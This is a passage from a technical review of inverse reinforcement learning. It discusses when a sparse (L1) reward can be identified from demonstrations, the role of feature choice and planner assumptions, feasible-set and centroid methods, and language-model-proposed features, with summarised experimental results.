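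They tried the test on 5 by 5 grids with four actions and a deadline of 15 steps. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square or left it where it was. The policy determined the reward up to a constant from any starting square, but not when the agent had no chance of staying put. This is probably because the agent then alternates between black and white squares, as on a chessboard, so the total bonus from rewarding black squares depends only on the starting colour and doesn't affect behaviour. Cao and colleagues use the same argument to prove that identification fails in any environment where the agent must cycle through sets of states in a fixed order.

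Barriers also made rewards ambiguous. In one grid, the agent started inside a strip of squares that it could leave but not re-enter, and the free directions in the reward lay along that strip. In another, a wall forced the agent up the left column before it could go anywhere else, and the rewards in that column were ambiguous.

Shehab and colleagues resolved the second case by assuming that the reward depended only on two features, the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. In three of the four placements they tried, the policy determined both weights exactly. In the fourth, a constant remained free. This would happen, for example, if the two landmarks were in opposite corners, because the distances to them would then always add up to eight. With only two features, this test was far from a search through hundreds of candidates.

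### Rewards that change over time

If the reward can change at every step, a deadline no longer helps, because each step adds its own unknown rewards. Shehab and colleagues (2025) choose among the compatible rewards by minimizing either the number of changes over time or the number of underlying features.

The first search uses the exact algorithm described earlier, which extends each interval of constant reward as far back as possible. It finds the start of each interval by bisection, so it solves about k·log T linear systems when the reward changes k times in T steps.

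Potential shaping is what makes this greedy approach safe. One might worry that the reward chosen for a later interval alters the state values at the end of the earlier one and forces an extra change there. But if the values at the end of an interval change by δ(s), adding δ(s) − γE[δ(s′)] to the reward at every step of the interval restores the same policy and keeps the reward constant over time. (The paper's own proof adjusts only the last step, which would make the reward vary within the interval, but shaping every step in this way repairs the argument.)

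Because of the same freedom, the algorithm finds when the reward changed, but within an interval it may return any constant reward that fits. Shehab and colleagues therefore measured the timing of the changes in their experiments. They simulated ten reward functions with five changes each, on a 5 by 5 grid with five actions and 50 time steps. The agreement score below is 1 when the intervals match the true ones and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

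| Data | Average number of changes found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 trajectories | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 800,000 trajectories | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The algorithm needs so many trajectories partly because it has to estimate a separate policy at each time step. With 25 states and 50 steps there are 1,250 sets of choice probabilities, and 200,000 trajectories give each set 8,000 observations on average. At the 99.99% confidence level that Shehab and colleagues chose, the margin of error on each probability is about 0.025. The equations for the reward use the logarithm of the probability, and for an action with a probability of 0.2, this margin allows an error of about 0.14 in the logarithm. Each change in the true reward added random amounts of at most 0.1 to 0.4, so errors of that size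 can hide much of a change. The algorithm never found more changes than there were, so with too little data it gives an explanation that is too simple, which may be preferable to one with invented changes.

For the second search, Shehab and colleagues replace the rank with the convex substitute described earlier, the sum of the singular values (also called the nuclear norm). In their test, the true reward had two features, one for being at home and one for being at a source of water, with weights that drifted randomly. The recovered features closely resembled the true ones, but only after Shehab and colleagues aligned the two sets, which an observer who didn't already know the true features could not do.

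They also tested whether the recovered reward transfers. They learned the reward from the exact policy on the open grid, then computed the best policy for that reward on a grid with walls and on one with sticky squares, where any action fails with probability 0.8. The scores are log-likelihoods of trajectories from the true expert in the new grid, so higher is better.

| Source of the policy | Walls | Sticky squares |
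|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with the smallest nuclear norm | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Expert's old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method with drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The new reward closed 94% of the gap between the old policy and the ideal one on the grid with walls, and 73% on the sticky grid. The two earlier methods did worse than keeping the old policy in three of the four comparisons, so learning a reward does not guarantee better transfer than imitation. The new method may have succeeded because adding a different potential at each step would usually raise the rank, so a low-rank reward can contain less hidden shaping. These results cover only one pair of grids and one kind of reward, and the true reward had exactly the structure that the method is designed to find.

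### A second discount factor or environment

Instead of assuming more about the reward, an observer can watch the expert under different conditions. In the café example, suppose a second expert has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. Her policy gives

w_off + 0.5w_bus − 1.5w_stay = 0.5.

Subtracting this from the first expert's equation leaves 0.4(w_bus − w_stay) = 0.4, so being at the café is worth 1 more than staying in. Substituting back shows that setting off is worth the same as staying in. The three explanations that no amount of data could separate now give different predictions. The true expert would set off 60% of the time, one who likes setting off 67%, and one who dislikes staying in 63%. Watching the original expert after the road closes would distinguish the explanations equally well.

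Adding a constant to every reward still leaves the policy unchanged. Rewards of 1 for both actions at the café fit both experts, and so do rewards of −1 for both actions at home. Each reward function has two non-zero weights whose absolute values sum to 2, so we can't use sparsity or the L1 norm to tell whether the expert likes the café or dislikes her home. The difference would matter if she could leave both places for good.

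Cao and colleagues prove that two softmax experts with the same reward are enough to identify it up to a constant if their discount factors or dynamics differ in the right way. Rolland and colleagues give an equivalent condition that is easier to check. They subtract one expert's equations from the other's, which cancels the shared reward and leaves two unknown values per state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the resulting equations has rank 2|S| − 1. In 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. On a grid of 100 squares, changing either the amount of noise in the movements or the discount factor was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

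For a list of features, the observer can stack the reduced matrices NF from the two environments. With 25 states and five actions, the second environment can raise the limit on the number of determined weights from 100 to 124. Further environments cannot raise it to 125, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the policy. Each new environment can also raise the spark. In the café example, the spark rises from 2 to 4, which is enough to guarantee recovery of any reward with one non-zero weight.

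When the observer has to estimate the dynamics, Rolland and colleagues replace the exact rank condition with a threshold. The second-smallest singular value of the matrix must exceed the product of √(2|A|), the larger discount factor, and the error in the estimated transition matrices. For five actions and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 2.8 times the error.

Sometimes the reward cannot be fully identified but does not need to be. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards learned from two experts predict behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a grid with wind, which the agent cannot influence. After they had observed four experts in different winds, a fifth added no information. A reward compatible with the observed experts differed from the true reward but still gave the right policy for a new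 wind distribution.

Their economic example combines several experts with a short list of features. A firm decides how much to invest, given its capital and its productivity, which it does not control. The model has 400 states, so identifying an unrestricted reward from two firms would require a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. When the reward could depend only on sales, remaining capital and investment, the rank reached the 803 needed to determine all three weights exactly. Productivity affects the reward only through sales, so restricting the features removed the part of the reward that observations could not reveal.

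### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who can choose the environments in which an optimal expert acts. They call ambiguity in the reward's scale and additive constant representational, because neither affects behaviour in any of their environments. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental and prove that well-chosen environments can remove it to any desired accuracy.

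Their procedure gives each state its own reward, which does not have to be sparse, and assumes that the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay in her state or move to its partner, which shows which one she prefers. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the expert a choice between staying in a state and a lottery that sends her permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α through bisection, the experimenter measures the rewards of all the other states at the same time. The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where ε is the allowed error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

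Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze. The true reward was sparse, with 10 in one square, 1 in five others and zero in the other 94. The observer knew the expert's full policy in each maze and inferred the reward with Ng and Russell's L1-penalised linear program. With a single maze, the largest error in any square was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and penalty they tried. Some of this error probably comes from the linear program, which tends to push rewards to the largest permitted size.

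Adding mazes greatly reduced the error. Amin and Singh compared random mazes with a greedy rule that picks the maze expected to rule out the largest volume of remaining rewards if the expert gives the least informative response. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The greedy rule needed only 16 mazes to match the better random method's 25-maze error. The penalty was λ = 0.5 throughout, and much smaller values gave similar results, so the improvement came from the choice of mazes and not from tuning the penalty.

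## Whether the sparsest reward is the true one

An L1 penalty picks one reward out of the many that fit the data. To believe that this reward is the expert's own, an observer needs an argument with three steps:

1. The expert's reward depends on only a few features.
2. Those features are on the observer's list.
3. A reward that fits with few non-zero weights is therefore probably the expert's.

Under good conditions the argument is strong. Suppose a softmax expert's exact choice probabilities supply ten equations for 200 weights, and every ten columns of A are linearly independent. Any ten features can then fit the data, so a fit with ten non-zero weights is no evidence of sparsity. A fit with five is another matter. If the true weights were 200 arbitrary numbers, y could be any list of ten numbers, and the chance of its lying exactly in the span of five columns would be zero. By the same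 reasoning, k + 1 equations make the sparsest fit the true one for almost every reward with k non-zero weights. (The 2k equations of the spark theorem cover every such reward, including the rare coincidences.)

Demonstrations can fall short of these conditions at every step.

### Sparse in which features?

Whether a reward is sparse depends on the list of features as well as on the expert. Suppose a longer towpath has 100 places in a row, and a walker earns a reward of 1 at every place from place 51 onwards. If each place has its own feature, her reward has 50 non-zero weights. If feature j instead marks whether she is at place j or beyond it, her reward has one non-zero weight, on feature 51. For a walker who earns a reward only at place 51, the first list gives one non-zero weight and the second gives two.

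Replacing the features φ with Bφ, where B is an invertible matrix, and the weights w with (Bᵀ)⁻¹w leaves the reward unchanged in every situation. Depending on B, the new weights can have anywhere from one to d non-zero entries. A change of units alters only the L1 norm, but a change of basis can also change the number of non-zero weights. The data cannot show which set of features is correct, since both express the same rewards.

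In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues show how much the choice of features can matter. They simulated people comparing pairs of robot trajectories, trained a neural network to assign rewards whose totals predicted these preferences, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward. In one task, a robot arm scratches a person's itch. A scratch counts only if the arm touches the right area, has moved since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network received all of this information, but the robot still failed when they added data, enlarged the network and removed irrelevant features. It did far better once they added one feature that marked a successful scratch.

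By contrast, the true reward for the simulated half-cheetah, a running robot, depends almost entirely on forward velocity, which the network received directly. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward roughly matched the true one.

There is less evidence that people's preferences are sparse in the features a designer happens to have. In Yao and colleagues' language-model experiment, the number of selected features was still growing at the largest dataset size.

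### When a relevant feature is missing

Suppose the expert also cares about a feature that is not on the list. If its column of differences would be a_u and its weight is v, the data are

y = Aw + v·a_u.

If some combination of the listed columns equals a_u, say a_u = Ac, then the weights w + vc on the listed features fit perfectly. Each feature in the combination takes over part of the missing feature's effect. When there are more listed features than equations, the listed columns usually span every possible y, so such a combination exists for any missing feature, and the observer sees no misfit that would reveal the omission. In the five-feature example, leaving out feature 2 produces four sparsest explanations, each with two features that the expert does not care about, and all four reproduce her choice probabilities exactly.

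Tien and colleagues tested the effect of a missing feature in a task where a robot feeds a person with a spoon. When the reward network received everything that affected the true reward, the trained robot succeeded in 97% of attempts. When they hid the information about the food, it succeeded in 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food. The network had put extra weight on the distance to the mouth, and also on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that did not affect the true reward. A robot trained on the true reward, with the same information hidden from it, succeeded in 99% of attempts, so the failure came from the learned reward, not from the information missing from the robot's observations.

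A complete list does not guarantee success either. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts unseen comparisons well but leads to poor behaviour when a robot maximises it. With nothing hidden and 52,326 comparisons for training, they found it in three tasks:

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
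|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, fast joint movements were slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Under the learned reward, this behaviour averaged 45, compared with 3 for a robot that had learned to reach the target.

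The held-out comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data, so they contained the same accidental correlations. When the answers were noisy, some networks with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. An observer who chooses λ by held-out likelihood could likewise select a reward that predicts better but leads to worse behaviour.

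These experiments used neural networks and comparisons, without an L1 penalty, so they do not test sparse methods directly. In the reaching task, performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features, which favours feature selection. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the main error there concerned a relevant feature. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward movement towards the back of the head instead of closeness to the mouth. A method could make the same mistake even if it selected the correct features.

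### Equally sparse explanations

Even with a complete list, several rewards may be equally sparse. The cyclist's exact log-odds of 4.8 for the canal path give one equation, which any one of the four features can satisfy alone. The explanations differ when the council opens the new road, which is quiet, flat and short but has no trees:

| Explanation | Weights | Chance of choosing the new road over the canal |
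|---|---|---|
| Dislikes traffic | −2.53 | 50% |
| Dislikes hills | −5.33 | 50% |
| Likes shade | 2.53 | 0.8% |
| Likes long rides | 5.33 | 0.8% |
| Dislikes distance and traffic (true) | −1 and −3 | 71% |

None of the sparsest explanations is right, and they lead to different predictions about whether she will ever use the new road. Her true reward has two non-zero weights, so even under good conditions an observer would need three equations to recover it.

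Irrelevant features can more easily fit inequalities from an optimal expert by chance. With 200 candidate features there are 400 one-feature explanations, since the expert may like or dislike each feature. If an irrelevant explanation has an even chance of fitting each comparison, about 12 of the 400 will fit all of the first five. Each further independent comparison halves that number. But if two features always change together, each comparison rules out both or neither.

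*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions an example from the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and agents confused running to the right with getting the coin. The agents received the true reward, so their mistake was not in inferring it. But an observer watching a skilled player on the same levels could explain the play with either of two rewards, each with one non-zero weight, and would need to see a level with the coin somewhere else to learn which was correct.

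### An expert of unknown rationality

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the pair that produced it.

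Any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores its reward and always produces π. The following pairs all give the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows π | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for the rest | Everything the person does is exactly what she wants |
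| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for the rest | Everything she does is the opposite of what she wants |
| A reasonable planner p | A reasonable reward R | She pursues R with ordinary human failings |
| −p, which does with any reward what p does with its negative | −R | She wants the reverse of R and fails systematically |

Simplicity does little to help choose among them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Applying a planner to its reward produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. A short program can build each of the first three pairs from π, so those pairs are about as simple as possible. Adding two minus signs takes almost no extra code, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

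They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the first three, because it has to include the size of every bias. Irrelevant numbers, for instance, influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single character. The results hold for languages in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short.

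The number of non-zero weights is a different measure of simplicity, and it does better against one of these pairs. If each state and action has its own feature, a reward of 1 for every action in π needs at least one non-zero weight per state, so a penalty on non-zero weights would reject it in favour of a reward with two non-zero weights. But the zero reward is the sparsest of all, and −R has as many non-zero weights as R and the same L1 norm. L1 methods exclude the zero reward and −R only by fixing the planner in advance, as optimal or softmax. Observing the person in more environments does not help, since the same pairs can account for her behaviour there too.

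A milder error about the planner can distort the reward without changing its support. In the café example, an observer who believes the expert's discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9 can explain the same policy exactly with a reward of 1.53 instead of 1 for being at the café. The two rewards are equally sparse, but they would predict different behaviour if the café were further away.

### Learning the biases as well

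One reply is that an observer can reasonably assume people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. This excludes the zero reward and many reversed ones. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that an observer can make progress with such assumptions, which they call normative because behaviour alone cannot establish them. How much an observer has to assume is still an open question.

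Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* why the usual softmax assumption is not enough. A student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who treats the lapse as random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the wrong bias may do worse. One who assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards would infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An L1 method with "hours of writing at night" among its features could give that feature a positive weight for the same reason.

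Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, assuming that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption still allows a demonstrator who reliably minimises −R, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

Their simulated demonstrators moved around a grid with good and bad squares. Some gave in to small nearby rewards, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues modeled the unknown planner with a neural network that approximates value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. In the version with known rewards, they first trained the network to reproduce the demonstrators' policies, then held it fixed and adjusted the reward in each new task until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's. In the other version,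 they kept the network close to optimal planning while learning the rewards.

Learning the planner could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias, and the near-optimal version worked better across different kinds of demonstrator. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced accuracy by much more than learning the biases increased it, even when some rewards were known. This was a limitation of the networks available in 2019, and better ones might change this result. The experiment therefore supports the reply in principle, but in practice an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions can be the better choice.

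A person's biases can make their rewards easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, while an optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism can tell from the optimist's choice which reward is larger.

### Keeping every feasible reward

An observer can keep every reward consistent with the data, called the feasible set, instead of choosing the sparsest one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this set to learn from several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the observer states a bound ε on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy, which rules out every reward under which the shortfall would exceed ε. The joint feasible set contains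 the rewards that remain for every demonstrator, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. Together the demonstrators covered all the portals, though none was close to optimal. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

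Compared with an L1 method, this approach keeps rival explanations and tolerates systematic errors, as long as the bounds are right. Bounds that are too tight can exclude the true reward, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown. The approach also does not produce a short list of features. A robot needs one reward to act on, and the set always includes a constant reward, which favors no policy over another. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. An L1 penalty could not distinguish between the candidates, because they must be non-negative and sum to 1, so they all have the same L1 norm.

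### Averages and worst cases

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average the rewards in the feasible set. Because value is linear in the reward, the policy that does best on average across the set is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. For a softmax expert, every feasible reward is log π(a|s) plus potential shaping by some function of the state. Lazzati and Metelli let that function vary within bounds symmetric about zero, so the shaping averages out and the centroid is log π(a|s), Rawat and Rust's logarithmic reward. For an optimal expert, after rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each state she visits and 0 for her other actions there. This is also the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's second pair.

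The centroid requires no λ and no knowledge of the dynamics, and an observer can estimate it by counting actions. It also avoids an arbitrary choice among feasible rewards. But it is rarely sparse, since log π(a|s) is non-zero for every action that the expert does not take with certainty, and an agent using it tends to repeat old actions in new surroundings. In the café example, a softmax agent with this reward would still set off 64% of the time after the road closed, while the true expert would do so 50% of the time, so averaging does no better there than choosing the sparsest reward.

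A more cautious observer can choose the answer whose largest possible error across the feasible rewards is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another. In their example, the observer has six pieces of feedback about how much Alice values a ball, a square and a triangle. The true difference between two policies is 0.39, but under the feasible rewards it ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, is wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

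The range also shows that the feedback is not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers. An L1 method would return one answer without showing this uncertainty. But the worst-case approach can be too cautious, is hard to compute for many other questions, and does not identify which features matter.

An observer can check an L1 fit with a similar calculation, finding the lowest and highest predictions among all weights that fit the data and have an L1 norm close to the minimum. The calculation is still a linear program. For the cyclist, the weights with the smallest norm give log-odds between −4.8 and 0 for the new road over the canal. Allowing a norm 50% larger widens the range to −6.0 to 1.2, which includes the true value of 0.9. The range is so wide that the observer needs more data before predicting her choice.

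### Asking for the features

The remaining approach is to get better features before fitting any weights. Bobu and colleagues let people teach a robot one feature at a time with a feature trace. To teach distance from a laptop, a person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and guides it away. The method assumes the feature gets steadily weaker along the way, so a trace with 20 states gives 190 ordered pairs from which to learn the feature. Traces are easier to collect than numerical ratings, which people give unreliably. In the online version, the robot asks for a trace when a person's correction suggests its feature list is incomplete.

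Rewards learned from features that people had taught usually generalised better than those of a neural network trained on the raw states, although the results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator. With only a few features, a short demonstration may supply enough equations to determine every weight, so the observer no longer has to assume sparsity. However, the person has to do more work and has to notice which features matter. An L1 method can pick out a feature that nobody thought to mention, as long as it is in the list of candidates.

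*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to propose features. Its method, ALGAE, fits a maximum entropy reward to the current features and computes the best trajectory under it. It then gives OpenAI's GPT-4o this trajectory and the human demonstration, and asks for one feature that explains the difference. The model writes code to compute the feature, and the cycle repeats until the two trajectories are close. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, ALGAE adds one feature at a time to explain what the current fit gets wrong, but it also draws on the language model's general knowledge.

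Peng and colleagues scored each learned reward by the behaviour it produced in new situations, from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best. These are the scores for a simulated arm carrying a cup to new goals:

| Source of the features | Keep the cup away from a laptop | Keep the cup away from a person |
|---|---|---|
| ALGAE, one feature at a time | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Language model, all features at once | 0.53 | 0.54 |
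| Language model, features and weights | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| All 97 state variables | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Random trajectory | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The full list of state variables did barely better than chance, which again shows how much the choice of features matters. Asking for all the features at once produced many irrelevant ones. An L1 penalty is meant to prune such a list, but Peng and colleagues did not test one, so the experiment does not show whether ALGAE would beat it.

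The simulations also gave ALGAE information that a real observer would lack, because its stopping rule compared trajectories on the true features. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge when to stop instead. They add that the method works only if the language model's prior matches what the person wants. Someone with an unusual preference would benefit least, because the model would be unlikely to suggest the feature that explains it.
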